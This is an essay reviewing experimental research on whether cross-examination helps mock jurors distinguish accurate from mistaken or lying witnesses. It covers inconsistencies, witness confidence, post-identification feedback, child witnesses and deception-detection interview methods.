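Lawyers put effort into finding contradictions between a witness's testimony and earlier statements. Public defenders rated this as one of the more important tasks in preparing for trial, according to a survey cited by Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995) in *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*. Florida's standard jury instructions told jurors to consider consistency when judging accuracy. Potential jurors seem inclined to do so anyway. In *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999), they considered conflicts with earlier statements the strongest sign that testimony is inaccurate.

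Berman and colleagues measured how much contradictions weaken a witness's testimony. They showed 100 undergraduates a 25-minute video in which a bank teller testified about an armed robbery, with a script based on a real deposition. In one version, the teller's testimony was consistent. In the others, the defence lawyer asked whether she had given a different answer in an earlier interview, and she admitted that she had but stood by her current answer. Some of these contradictions concerned the robber: whether he was clean-shaven, whether he wore sunglasses or a watch, and the colour of his jacket. Others concerned details such as the model of his car and whether a security guard was present. Twenty-five students watched each version and rated the teller on scales from 0 to 6.

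| Contradictions about | Guilty votes | Credibility | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 3.12 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| The robber | 12% | 1.96 | 2.00 | 3.36 |
| Peripheral details | 20% | 1.88 | 1.68 | 3.16 |
| Both | 8% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.48 |

Four contradictions lowered the teller's credibility rating by more than a point but hardly changed her honesty rating. Jurors apparently concluded that she had a poor memory, not that she was lying. A lawyer would want them to draw that conclusion about an honest witness.

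Jurors seem to draw little distinction between details that bear on the witness's memory of the culprit and details that don't. In their ratings, a contradiction about the car did as much harm as one about the robber. Contradictions about the robber significantly reduced guilty votes and contradictions about peripheral details did not, but the two groups that heard only one kind of contradiction differed by just two guilty votes, three against five.

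The effect on verdicts is also less certain than the effect on credibility. Ratings of the defendant's guilt did not differ significantly between versions, although according to the paper's summary, jurors saw him as less culpable. In an earlier experiment, published by R. C. L. Lindsay and three co-workers in 1986, the witness contradicted herself only about the culprit's hair colour, and verdicts did not change significantly. Berman and colleagues suggest that several contradictions may do more damage than one. Their teller was also unconvincing to begin with, since only 32% of jurors convicted when her testimony was consistent, compared with 43% in the 1986 experiment.

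The teller was an actress, so the jurors had no real identification to judge. The experiment shows that exposing contradictions makes jurors believe a witness less. This helps a jury only if witnesses who contradict themselves are more often mistaken about the culprit.

Inconsistent testimony is apparently not a reliable sign that a witness is mistaken. Berman and colleagues report a series of studies by Ronald Fisher and Brian Cutler in which inconsistencies did not predict whether a witness had made an accurate identification. Fisher and Cutler suggested that consistency depends on factors such as the type of interview, which may not affect whether a witness recognises a face.

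Contradictions may be somewhat more useful for judging a witness's description of events. In the second part of *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, witnesses watched a film of a robbery and were interviewed about it twice, two weeks apart. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variation in the overall accuracy of their testimony, which means a correlation of at most about 0.32. At that correlation, if consistency and accuracy both followed bell curves, about 60% of the witnesses in the less consistent half would also be in the less accurate half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Combining the number of contradictions with the overall agreement between interviews predicted accuracy somewhat better than either measure alone.

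The same study also found that accuracy about one kind of detail did not predict accuracy about other kinds, or overall. A witness who has described a jacket as both blue and black must have been wrong at least once, and jurors have good reason to doubt what she says about the jacket. The usual courtroom argument is that they should therefore also doubt her identification of the man, but this assumes a link between the two memories that the study did not find.

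Some contradictions may be better signs of error than others. CREST's *When does inconsistency matter*, a guide for interviewers from a British centre for security research, explains that people normally recall events somewhat differently from one occasion to the next, and that only certain types of inconsistency go with a higher risk of error. A cross-examiner has little reason to raise only those types, because any contradiction that jurors take seriously will help the defence.

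### Jurors do react to damaging evidence

Cross-examination may also fail because jurors ignore what it reveals. Elizabeth Loftus seemed to have shown this in 1974. She gave 150 people a written summary of a case in which a robber had killed someone in a grocery store. With only circumstantial evidence, 18% voted to convict. When a store clerk also identified the defendant, 72% did. In a third version, the defence proved that the clerk had very poor eyesight, had not been wearing his glasses and could not have seen the robber from where he stood, yet 68% still voted to convict. Loftus concluded that jurors believe eyewitnesses too readily.

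Later experiments mostly contradict Loftus. Cutler and Penrod describe several. In one, Weinberg and Baron gave Loftus's materials to 217 undergraduates. In another, McCloskey and colleagues wrote a more realistic summary with opening statements and a cross-examination. *The Discrediting Effect in Eyewitness Testimony* (Kennedy and Haygood, 1992) reports three more experiments, run to find out why the results disagreed. The table gives the percentage of participants who voted to convict.

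| Experiment | No eyewitness | Unchallenged eyewitness | Discredited eyewitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loftus | 18% | 72% | 68% |
| Weinberg and Baron, first experiment | 32% | 57% | 29% |
| McCloskey and colleagues | 13% | 42% | 17% |
| Kennedy and Haygood, first experiment | 27% | 42% | 19% |
| Kennedy and Haygood, second experiment | 30% | 52% | 23% |
| Kennedy and Haygood, third experiment | 28% | 72% | 36% |

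Excluding Loftus, the averages are 26% without an eyewitness, 53% with an unchallenged eyewitness and 25% with a discredited one. On average, then, the discrediting evidence eliminated the effect of the testimony.

The figures for Weinberg and Baron and for Kennedy and Haygood's third experiment combine several versions of the discrediting evidence. In the third experiment, Kennedy and Haygood also tested whether Loftus's witness had kept his credibility because he repeated his identification after the defence discredited him. Repeating it didn't help, as the conviction rate was 27% when he did so and 44% when he did not.

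Weinberg and Baron also ran a second experiment, but Cutler and Penrod's account of it is inconsistent. They report conviction rates of 53% with no eyewitness, 31% with an unchallenged one and 29% with a discredited one who reaffirmed his identification, yet they conclude that the discrediting evidence significantly reduced convictions. The figures are probably mislabeled. The conclusion would make sense if the 53% were for the unchallenged eyewitness and the two lower figures were for discredited ones.

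When Cavoukian repeated Loftus's study in 1980, convictions fell only from 35% to 30% when the eyewitness was discredited. Saunders, Vidmar and Hewitt (1983) found a drop from 45% to 35%, or from 48% to 24% when the judge warned jurors about identification evidence. But Elliott, Farrington and Manheimer (1988), in *Eyewitnesses Credible and Discredible*, found that discrediting testimony was "fully effective" in two robbery cases, whether the other evidence was strong or weak. Kennedy and Haygood concluded that their results do not support Loftus's claim that jurors believe eyewitnesses too readily.

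Jurors were right to disregard a witness who could not have seen the robber, because he could only be guessing. But these experiments do not show that jurors can tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, since all the witnesses were characters in a written story. Real cross-examiners also seldom find anything so damaging. The experiments, together with the results on contradictions and side details, suggest that jurors react strongly to flaws that a lawyer makes obvious, whether or not those flaws have much to do with accuracy.

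Jurors can also miss an important flaw. Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine staged an act of vandalism, then gave witnesses either neutral lineup instructions or biased ones that encouraged them to assume the vandal was in the lineup. When he was absent, 78% of witnesses picked an innocent person after biased instructions, compared with 33% after neutral ones. When he was present, the instructions made little difference, with 75% picking him after biased instructions and 83% after neutral ones.

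Wells later described this experiment to 80 students and asked them to predict the results. They expected false identifications from 16% of witnesses after biased instructions and 18% after neutral ones. If the culprit is in half of all lineups, and we ignore witnesses who pick an innocent person when the culprit is present, Malpass and Devine's figures imply that an identification would be right about 72% of the time after neutral instructions and 49% after biased ones. The students' predictions imply that it would be right at least 80% of the time in either case. If a lawyer got a police officer to admit to giving biased instructions, jurors who shared the students' expectations might not see that the admission was important.

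### Confidence in the witness box

Jurors rely heavily on how sure a witness seems. In the 1979 experiment, witnesses' confidence had a correlation of 0.53 with jurors' belief in them but only 0.05 with the correctness of jurors' decisions, so jurors were hardly more likely to be right about a confident witness than about a hesitant one.

People expect confidence to be a far better guide to accuracy than it is. Wells had students read about an experiment in which witnesses' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and estimate how likely a particular witness was to be right. They gave a probability of 0.83 for a witness who was "completely certain" and 0.28 for one who was "somewhat uncertain".

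Witnesses usually know that cross-examination is coming, and preparing for it can increase mistaken witnesses' confidence, which a cross-examiner might hope to shake. Wells, Ferguson and R. C. L. Lindsay demonstrated this in 1981 with 20 witnesses who had correctly identified the culprit and 18 who had picked an innocent person. After the identifications, the researchers warned some of the witnesses that the defence lawyer would probably be antagonistic, press them on details and try to catch them in inconsistencies. They also gave these witnesses sample questions and told them to prepare. The others got no warning. At the end of the cross-examination, all the witnesses rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, and mock jurors judged whether they were right.

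| Witnesses | Confidence of accurate | Confidence of mistaken | Accurate believed | Mistaken believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned | 5.25 | 3.83 | 40% | 44% | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Warned | 5.33 | 6.08 | 45% | 73% | −0.74 | −0.24 |

Here too, d′ and c are calculated from the belief rates. The warning hardly affected accurate witnesses, but it made unsure, mistaken witnesses the most confident and most widely believed in the experiment. A juror choosing between an accurate and a mistaken witness, both of whom had prepared, would have picked the accurate one about 30% of the time. Wells and his co-workers thought the witnesses had convinced themselves by rehearsing.

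Cutler and Penrod suggest that accurate witnesses' confidence did not rise with rehearsal because it was already near the top of the scale. This isn't very persuasive, since accurate witnesses averaged about 5.3 out of 7 and the mistaken ones who had prepared reached 6.08. Rehearsal may mainly raise the confidence of people who begin with doubts, and more of the mistaken witnesses may have had them.

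The belief rates are less certain than the change in confidence. The study had only 38 witnesses, about ten in each group, and the warning's effect on belief narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). Among unwarned witnesses, the accurate ones were clearly more confident than the inaccurate ones, but jurors believed them slightly less often, even though belief generally rose with perceived confidence. With so few witnesses, that could easily be chance.

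Jurors couldn't tell which witnesses had prepared. They thought more than a third of the witnesses had been coached, but their suspicions were unrelated to who had received the warning.

Besides preparation, information about another witness can change a witness's confidence. C. A. Elizabeth Luus and Gary Wells (1994) studied pairs of witnesses who had all picked an innocent person, and told some of them what the other had supposedly done. On a ten-point scale, confidence averaged 6.90 among witnesses who heard nothing, 8.77 among those told that the other witness had picked the same person, and 3.57 among those told that the other had said the culprit was not in the lineup. Since all the witnesses were mistaken, these differences did not reflect accuracy. Mock jurors still rated the more confident witnesses as much more accurate.

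Correcting the information did little to lower witnesses' confidence. Some witnesses heard that their partner had picked the same person and then, within two minutes, that the partner had withdrawn the identification. Their confidence still averaged 8.53. A police officer who tells a witness that they chose correctly can inflate confidence in much the same way. Months later, a cross-examiner may be able to show that the witness had no good reason to become so sure, but the witness may still sound sure.

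### Confidence at the first lineup

For a long time, many psychologists concluded that eyewitness confidence is a poor guide to accuracy no matter when it is measured. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cited a review in which 18 of 31 studies had found no significant correlation between the two. They contrasted this with surveys in which 56% of jurors, 73% of police officers and 75% of prosecutors, but only 40% of defence lawyers, believed that confident witnesses were more often right.

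The police and prosecutors were closer to right than this suggests. Gary Wells, whose experiments had shown how badly confidence on the witness stand misled jurors, reviewed the evidence again with Wixted in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017). They concluded that confidence is highly informative if the police record it immediately, at the witness's first lineup, and run that lineup properly, so that the suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers and the officer doesn't influence the choice. Under these conditions, both staged-crime experiments and studies in police departments consistently found that adults who were highly confident in identifying a suspect were very likely to be right.

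Part of the earlier pessimism about witness confidence came from relying on correlations, which can look weak even when confidence is very useful. Suppose 100 witnesses identify someone, half with high confidence and half with low. If 90% of the confident witnesses are right and 60% of the unsure ones are, the error rate is four times as high among the unsure witnesses, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy is only about 0.35. The American Psychological Association told a court in 2014 that the relationship was weak, citing average correlations from just above 0 to 0.29. Correlations near the top of that range can accompany a substantial difference in error rates.

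Mistaken witnesses who were unsure at first have often become confident by the time of the trial. Jennifer Thompson, whose mistaken identification helped convict Ronald Cotton, was confident at his trial in 1985. When she first looked at the photographs, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy", and her confidence grew after the police encouraged her. Wixted and Wells report that this was typical of the cases in which DNA later cleared someone whom an eyewitness had misidentified. In the cases that the law professor Brandon Garrett examined, all the mistaken witnesses were highly confident at trial, but most had initially been unsure.

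Those cases alone could not show that early doubt is a sign of error, because they include no accurate witnesses. The laboratory and police studies include both accurate and mistaken witnesses, and in them, witnesses who were unsure at the first lineup were wrong much more often than those who were confident.

A change in a witness's confidence is more useful to a cross-examiner than a change in the colour of a jacket. If a witness said "I think" at the lineup and "I'm certain" in court, the contradiction concerns the identification itself, and Wixted and Wells would have jurors rely on the first statement. They add that low initial confidence is a reason to doubt the identification even if the police ran the lineup badly. High initial confidence is trustworthy only if they ran it well, because an unfair lineup can produce confident mistakes.

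Georgia's Supreme Court advised judges in 2005 not to tell jurors that they may consider a witness's certainty, and New Jersey's instructions describe confidence as generally unreliable. Wixted and Wells object that such rules don't distinguish confidence at the lineup from confidence at trial. A juror who follows them might sensibly disregard a witness's confidence at trial, but might also disregard that she was unsure when she first saw the photographs.

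Even with better instructions, the tactic depends on whether the police wrote down or recorded the witness's first words. Without that record, a lawyer has to ask the witness how sure she was at the time, and her answer may reflect confidence she has gained since. And if a mistaken witness was certain from the start, at a fair lineup, the lawyer has no early doubt to expose.

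## Do jurors judge better with cross-examination than without it?

Mock jurors can tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones fairly well without hearing any cross-examination. Smalarz and Wells (2014), in *Post-identification feedback to eyewitnesses impairs evaluators' abilities to discriminate*, filmed witnesses to a simulated crime as they told an interviewer what they had seen and whom they had picked from a lineup. The interviewer did not know which witnesses were right, and nobody cross-examined the witnesses. New participants then watched the recordings and believed 70% of the accurate witnesses but only 36% of the mistaken ones. This is a d′ of 0.88, which means that a juror given one witness of each kind would pick the accurate one about 73% of the time. Smalarz and Wells also found no sign that these jurors believed too many witnesses overall.

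In the experiments from 1979 to 1989, jurors who had watched a cross-examination usually did no better than chance. Differences other than cross-examination could explain the gap between these results and Smalarz and Wells's. Smalarz and Wells made every witness choose someone from the lineup, so their mistaken witnesses probably included people who would otherwise have said that the culprit wasn't there, and who sounded unsure when they testified. In the 1989 courtroom experiment, witnesses came back weeks later and prepared with a prosecutor, and preparation can make mistaken witnesses more confident.

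### Witnesses who hear that they were right

Smalarz and Wells gave some witnesses confirming feedback just after the lineup, telling them, "Good job! You got the guy." Jurors believed about 63% of the witnesses who heard this, whether accurate or mistaken, so d′ fell to about zero. Most of the change was in the mistaken witnesses, whose rate of being believed rose by 27 percentage points.

Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield had shown in 1998 how such a remark affects a witness. As Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe the experiment, 352 people watched security footage of a gunman entering a shop and then tried to pick him from five photographs, none of which showed him. Some then heard that they had identified the actual suspect. Compared with witnesses who heard nothing, they remembered being more certain, getting a better view and paying more attention to the gunman's face. Because the remark came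 after they had watched the footage and picked a photograph, it could only have changed how they remembered doing so. A 2014 review of later research found that 6% of mistaken witnesses were very confident without feedback, compared with 29% with it.

Smalarz (2015) offers one explanation in her dissertation, *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*. When people are asked how certain they were, they consult their memory, and if they remember too little to judge, they rely on what they have been told. Mistaken witnesses usually have weaker memories, so what they have been told changes their testimony more.

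The finding that jurors can discriminate without feedback has held up better than the finding that feedback destroys the ability. In the dissertation experiment, 162 jurors watched witnesses who were not cross-examined and believed 64% of the accurate ones and 44% of the mistaken ones, a d′ of 0.51. Feedback raised belief overall, from 50% to 59%, but did not significantly reduce discrimination. In one group of witnesses, it had no detectable effect on belief. Smalarz's after-the-fact guess is that a change in procedure was responsible. Her 2014 witnesses rated their certainty, view and attention on a computer before testifying, which may have made the feedback's effect stick, while the witnesses in that group went straight to the interview. Feedback probably makes the jurors' job harder, but it is unclear by how much.

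### The same witnesses with and without a cross-examination

Lebensfeld and Smalarz tested whether cross-examination could undo the effect of feedback on jurors' judgments of witnesses. Half of their 128 witnesses heard "Good job! You got the guy" after the lineup and half heard nothing, and all of them testified on camera a few minutes later. Each of the 128 mock jurors then watched four witnesses: one accurate and one mistaken witness who had received feedback, and one of each who had not. Half of the jurors saw only the direct examination, and the other half also saw the cross-examination. Nobody told the jurors about the feedback, so they could learn of it only from the cross-examination.

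The same experimenter conducted both examinations from a script. The cross-examination went as follows.

1. The experimenter asked whether the person running the lineup had said anything about the witness's choice. Witnesses who said no got the question again in more specific words.
2. If the witness reported feedback, the experimenter asked whether it might have influenced any of the testimony, and then asked separately about certainty, view and attention. Witnesses who denied an influence faced a follow-up challenge.
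3. The experimenter told these witnesses that, according to research, people who hear that they were right tend to report more certainty, a better view and closer attention. Might the same have happened to them? The experimenter pressed those who still said no.
4. Every witness, with or without feedback, rated his or her confidence once more.

The witnesses gave answers that would help a defence lawyer. All 64 who had received feedback reported it, 59 of them at the first question. When the experimenter asked about particular parts of their testimony, 78% conceded that the feedback might have influenced what they said about how certain they were, 53% about how much attention they had paid and 48% about how good their view was. By the last question, 92% had conceded that they might have been affected in the way the research described.

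Yet the jurors who heard all this were no less inclined to believe the witnesses.

| Witnesses | Jurors saw | Accurate believed | Mistaken believed | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Direct examination only | 66% | 36% | 30 points | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| No feedback | Direct and cross-examination | 75% | 30% | 45 points | 1.20 | −0.08 |
| Feedback | Direct examination only | 64% | 53% | 11 points | 0.28 | −0.22 |
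| Feedback | Direct and cross-examination | 72% | 61% | 11 points | 0.30 | −0.43 |

The d′ and c values are calculated from the belief rates. Cross-examination had no statistically significant effect on overall belief or on discrimination. Belief was higher with cross-examination in three of the four comparisons and lower only for mistaken witnesses who had received no feedback. The average belief rate across the four kinds of witness was 55% without cross-examination and 59% with it.

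Smalarz's dissertation also describes an experiment on cross-examination and feedback that Smalarz, Norris and Wells reported in 2014. The design and questions match so closely that this appears to be an earlier report of the same data. It should therefore not count as a second failure to find a benefit.

### How much the null result rules out

The nonsignificant result could mean that cross-examination had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. For witnesses who received no feedback, the gap between how often jurors believed accurate witnesses and how often they believed mistaken ones was 15 percentage points larger with cross-examination. If the effect is real, it is large, since jurors would be right about 73% of the time instead of about 65%.

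The 95% interval for the 15-point change runs from about −8 to +38 points. This is a rough calculation from the published percentages, not one that Lebensfeld and Smalarz made, and it treats all the judgments as independent, with 64 behind each belief rate. The data are therefore compatible with cross-examination making jurors slightly worse at telling the witnesses apart, and also with it more than doubling the gap. For witnesses who had received feedback, the gap did not change, but the interval is just as wide, at roughly 23 points either way.

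The judgments were not fully independent, since each juror made four and more than one juror judged each witness. This probably matters less than in the older experiments. There were 32 witnesses of each kind, compared with eight of each in the 1989 courtroom study, so one or two unusually convincing people could not have produced the result.

Lebensfeld and Smalarz mainly tested whether cross-examination helped jurors more with witnesses who had received feedback than with those who had not, as it would if it repaired the damage done by feedback. This test would not detect a benefit that was equal for both groups. They also tested whether cross-examination helped jurors tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones overall, and that effect was not significant either. Averaged across the two groups of witnesses, the gain was about 8 points, with an interval of about −8 to +24.

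The jurors' ratings of the witnesses also make a large benefit less likely. Jurors rated each witness on several ten-point scales, such as how convincing the witness was and how good a view the witness seemed to have had. Graded ratings usually reveal differences that yes-or-no answers miss, but the average of these ratings showed no sign of an effect of cross-examination (the smallest p value was .54).

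It is also hard to see what would have caused the 15-point improvement. Cross-examination barely challenged the witnesses who had received no feedback. They said twice that nobody had told them anything, and they restated their confidence. Jurors may have learned something from hearing accurate witnesses repeat that they were certain and mistaken witnesses repeat that they were not. If so, the repetition was what helped, and a friendly lawyer could have elicited it just as well. Chance seems the more likely explanation, though a replication with several hundred jurors would be worth running.

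The experiment is weaker evidence about skilled adversarial questioning, because the questioner followed a script that dealt almost entirely with the experimenter's feedback to the witness. The questioner did not ask about the lighting, the distance or the witness's earlier description, and couldn't follow up on a strange answer. Real jurors also hear from two lawyers with opposite aims, and the defence lawyer can return to a concession in the closing speech. On the other hand, the witnesses testified minutes after the lineup and remembered exactly what the experimenter had told them. After a year's delay, many real witnesses would not remember, so the lawyer would get fewer concessions.

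### Why the concessions did not help

The concessions did not separate accurate from mistaken witnesses, because almost everyone made them. Only five of the 64 witnesses who received feedback made no concession at the last question. Suppose half of the 64 were accurate. Even if all five were in that half, 84% of the accurate witnesses and 100% of the mistaken ones conceded, so hearing a concession should raise a juror's estimate that the witness is mistaken from 50% to only 54%. The experimenter assigned the feedback at random, so knowing that a witness had received it could not show whether the witness was right.

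Jurors also couldn't tell from the answers how much the feedback had inflated a witness's certainty. Witnesses who denied that it had affected their certainty were about as certain as those who admitted it, and both groups were more certain than witnesses who had received no feedback. Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest that people can't observe how a remark influences them, so they answer from a general theory about whether such remarks influence people. In the 1998 research on the gunman footage, 90% of witnesses correctly reported the feedback, but most denied that it had influenced them, and those who denied it were no less affected.

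All this explains why discrimination stayed the same, but not why jurors did not believe the witnesses less after hearing one after another concede that their testimony might be distorted. One of the two explanations Lebensfeld and Smalarz offer is that jurors do not know how damaging feedback is. That can't be the full explanation, because the questioner described the research aloud in every cross-examination of a witness who had received feedback. Jurors may not have trusted the description, or may not have known how much weight to give it.

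Their other explanation is that jurors took the feedback as evidence that the witness was right. If the person running the lineup tells a witness that she picked the culprit, a juror might reasonably assume that this person knows who the culprit is. In the experiment, the remark was worthless as evidence because mistaken witnesses heard it too. In a real case, the officer usually knows only whom the police suspect. When jurors learned of the remark, their belief in witnesses who had heard it rose by 8 points, whether those witnesses were accurate or mistaken. The rise could be due to chance, but Kulak and Smalarz found similarly mixed effects in a separate study, in which people watched a video of a biased lineup. Noticing the administrator's hints made viewers doubt the witness, but the video also directly increased their belief, presumably because they took the hints as a sign of who the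 culprit was.

The jurors missed useful information about these witnesses. Before testifying, the witnesses rated on a computer how certain they had been at the lineup. Among those with feedback, accurate witnesses averaged 84% and mistaken ones 66%, about one standard deviation apart. If the ratings followed bell curves, a person who saw only those numbers and chose the best cut-off could have classified about 69% of the witnesses correctly. The jurors, who saw and heard the witnesses, classified about 55% correctly. Smalarz and Wells noticed a similar mismatch in 2014 and speculated that feedback changes how witnesses come across in ways that rating scales don't capture.

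A lawyer might do better to play jurors a recording of the witness made before the feedback. In her dissertation, Smalarz filmed some witnesses answering questions about their certainty, view and attention immediately after the lineup, before they received any feedback. Experimenters who did not know which witnesses were right rated the accurate ones' answers higher, so the recordings contained information about accuracy. But jurors who watched them along with the later testimony did no better than jurors who watched the testimony alone. This was not a strong test, because feedback had not made accurate and inaccurate witnesses harder to tell apart in that experiment, which left little for the recordings to correct. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that jurors will make good use of an early statement of confidence just because it is informative.

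### Witnesses who change their answers

An identification is a single claim, and witnesses in these experiments generally stuck to it. Cross-examination can also make witnesses change their accounts of what happened, and jurors must then decide which version to believe.

*Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses, describes a 1988 experiment by John Turtle and Gary Wells in which eight-year-olds, 12-year-olds and adults watched a film of a simulated child abduction. The next day they answered ten direct-examination questions and ten cross-examination questions. Every age group was less accurate under cross-examination. Overall accuracy was 41% for the eight-year-olds, 65% for the 12-year-olds and 61% for the adults. Mock jurors then watched recordings of the testimony and tried to work out what had happened in the film. Cross-examination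 helped them more than direct examination did.

Turtle and Wells's result is the most favourable to cross-examination in any of these comparisons, but it is odd that jurors learned more from the worse answers. Perhaps witnesses gave themselves away when they were guessing, or perhaps jurors learned something about the film from the questions themselves. It is hard to say, because Turtle and Wells did not describe their questions in any detail. As Zajac and colleagues describe it, the experiment compared the two kinds of questioning rather than testing the effect of adding cross-examination to a direct examination that jurors had already heard. Zajac and colleagues give no belief rates, so the experiment is evidence that jurors' judgment improved in some way, but not of whether they became more or less willing to believe the witnesses.

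A changed answer should make jurors doubt the original only if inaccurate witnesses change their answers more often than accurate ones. Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station, interviewed them six weeks later, and eight months after that tried to talk them out of what they had said, using questions taken partly from transcripts of real trials. Eighty-five percent of the children changed at least one answer, and a third changed all of them. They were just as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a wrong one, so a listener could not infer from a change whether the first answer had been right. If 90% of a child's first answers are right, then nine out of ten such changes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

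When cross-examined, nine- and ten-year-olds were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, so a changed answer was a sign that the original was wrong. But they also changed 43% of their correct answers, and their accuracy fell considerably. Cross-examination can help more when the first account is badly wrong. In another study, experienced trial lawyers cross-examined 12 children aged three to five whom an interviewer had misled with suggestive questions. Many of the children who had come to believe something false gave up that belief, although the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

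Jurors may be able to allow for some of the changes that cross-examination causes in testimony. Preliminary work by Zajac and Hayne suggested that they could tell changes towards the truth from changes away from it, which would help them judge accuracy. In a later experiment by the same researchers, a child withdrew an allegation of abuse under cross-examination. Convictions fell when the questions had been suitable for a child, which is when a retraction deserves more weight. They did not fall significantly when the questions had been unsuitable. But the experiment measured verdicts, not whether they were correct, so it can't show that jurors became better at recognising true allegations.

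Cross-examination can also make a witness back down without persuading the jury. In *Hypnotic Interrogation, Pretrial Preparation, and Witness Testimony During Direct and Cross-examination*, Spanos, Quigley and colleagues (1991) showed people a videotaped shooting and questioned them twice. Before the second session, half received hypnotic suggestions meant to improve recognition. Hypnosis did not make them better at picking the gunman's photograph, but those who picked the wrong one were more confident. The witnesses who had picked someone later testified in a mock courtroom. Under cross-examination, hypnotised witnesses were still willing to disavow their identifications, whereas witnesses given confidence-building preparation mostly stood by theirs.

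The result describes how witnesses behaved and does not measure whether jurors believed them or could tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. It does suggest that whether a witness breaks down on the stand depends partly on whether a lawyer has prepared them. If so, jurors who treated holding firm as a sign of accuracy would be rewarding preparation, which both accurate and mistaken witnesses can receive.

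### Does belief fall for accurate and mistaken witnesses alike?

Lebensfeld and Smalarz provide the only belief rates for both kinds of witness with and without cross-examination. With cross-examination, belief in accurate witnesses rose by 9 points without feedback and by 8 points with feedback. These results don't fit the common summary of this research, that cross-examination lowers belief in accurate and inaccurate witnesses alike. By the same rough method as before, the interval for the change in overall belief runs from about −4 to +13 points, so their script may have produced a little general doubt, but probably not much.

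The summary may come from experiments that compared harsher questioning with milder questioning. When Wells and Leippe's questioner exposed witnesses' errors about the surroundings, belief fell for both accurate and inaccurate witnesses, but it fell much further for the accurate ones, so the two groups were not affected "alike". A lawyer who attacked every part of a witness's memory might well lower belief in both groups, but the experiments that compared cross-examination with none did not test such an attack on adult eyewitnesses. Under the milder questioning they did test, belief in adult eyewitnesses did not clearly change in either direction, and jurors may have become somewhat better at telling who was right.

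## Does cross-examination work better against liars and weak scientific evidence?

A witness who is sincerely mistaken gives a cross-examiner little to expose. Liars and experts who rely on weak studies look like easier targets. A liar's story may conflict with facts he doesn't know the lawyer has. A lawyer can ask an expert who relied on a badly designed study to describe the design and explain why it matters. In both cases, cross-examination might bring out flaws that are much more common in bad testimony than in good testimony.

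Experiments so far have found that cross-examination does little to help detect lying by adults. When experts testify, it has helped jurors recognise one kind of flaw in scientific evidence, a missing control group, but not several others.

### What liars do and what jurors look for

People are poor at spotting lies when nobody cross-examines the speaker. Greathouse (2009), in *Does Cross-Examination Help Jurors Detect Deception?*, cites a review in which laypeople correctly classified about 64% of truthful statements and 44% of lies. They therefore believed 56% of the lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. A 2017 meta-analysis by Jennifer Gongola and colleagues, described in Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, found that professionals and laypeople were generally no better than chance at detecting children's lies.

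Part of the trouble is that people look for the wrong signs. They expect liars to look away and fidget, but according to the research Greathouse reviews, looking away is unrelated to lying, and liars tend to move their hands and fingers less than other people. People also expect truthful accounts to stay the same, but over several interviews, liars tend to repeat their first story word for word, while truthful people are more likely to add new details.

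A cross-examiner can make those additions look suspicious. In *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decisionmaking*, Berman (1995) showed 300 people a videotaped robbery trial that depended on one eyewitness. When her testimony was consistent, 69% voted to convict. When the defence lawyer pointed out that she had never before mentioned four of her details, such as the robber's gold chain, 37% voted to convict. When she contradicted herself on the same four points, 20% did.

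The eyewitness in Berman's study followed a script, so the jurors had no real lie to detect. But if truthful witnesses are the ones who add details, a lawyer who attacks those additions will reduce jurors' belief in truthful witnesses more than in liars. Contradictions may be a better sign of lying, though Greathouse cites research suggesting that consistency in general is a poor guide.

### Letting a liar commit himself first

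Questioning can produce better signs of lying if the questioner knows something that the liar does not. Maria Hartwig and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2005 experiment on police interviews, which Greathouse describes. Participants went to a video shop to fetch a tape that lay under a briefcase, so everyone had to move the briefcase. The researchers told some participants to steal a wallet from inside it. Everyone then claimed to be innocent. The evidence against them was an eyewitness and fingerprints on the briefcase.

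When the interviewer began with this evidence, the thieves worked it into their stories, and observers who watched the recordings were poor at telling who was lying. In the other version, the interviewer asked for a free account first and revealed the evidence at the end. The thieves then gave fewer details than the innocent participants and were more likely to contradict the evidence. Observers were significantly better at recognising the lies.

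The method works because innocent people have no reason to hide that they moved a briefcase. A thief is tempted to leave it out or deny it, and then can't easily take it back. This kind of contradiction is common among liars and rare among truthful people, unlike an eyewitness's contradictions about a jacket or a car.

Lawyers usually question witnesses differently. The five trial manuals in Greathouse's survey all recommend leading questions and an early attack, which lets a liar know what he has to explain. By then he has also told his story under friendly questioning, often after preparing it with a lawyer, and he may already know what the evidence is. But the manuals are closer to Hartwig's method than Greathouse's summary of them suggests, because some of the advice she reports also uses late disclosure on a small scale. For a witness who has changed his story, the advice is to get him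 to repeat the new version without alerting him, stress its importance, and only then read out the old one.

### Liars in a mock courtroom

Greathouse tested both approaches, along with no cross-examination. Each student in her experiment went on a scavenger hunt with a partner who was secretly working for her. The partner found a wallet, called the student over to read a clue on it, and then either put it back or slipped it into his pocket. Afterwards, 106 students testified at the partner's trial for theft. Following instructions, some told the truth and others lied, either accusing an innocent man or protecting a guilty one. Witnesses who convinced three of their four jurors entered a draw for one of three $100 prizes.

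A third of the witnesses went through direct examination only. Another third also faced a conventional cross-examination, in which the lawyer began by revealing that a security camera had filmed the witness and the defendant next to the bag containing the wallet. The last third faced a cross-examination in which the lawyer saved the footage for the end. Research assistants who did not know which witnesses were lying played the lawyers. Greathouse edited the testimony into half-hour trials, and 419 members of the public each watched one.

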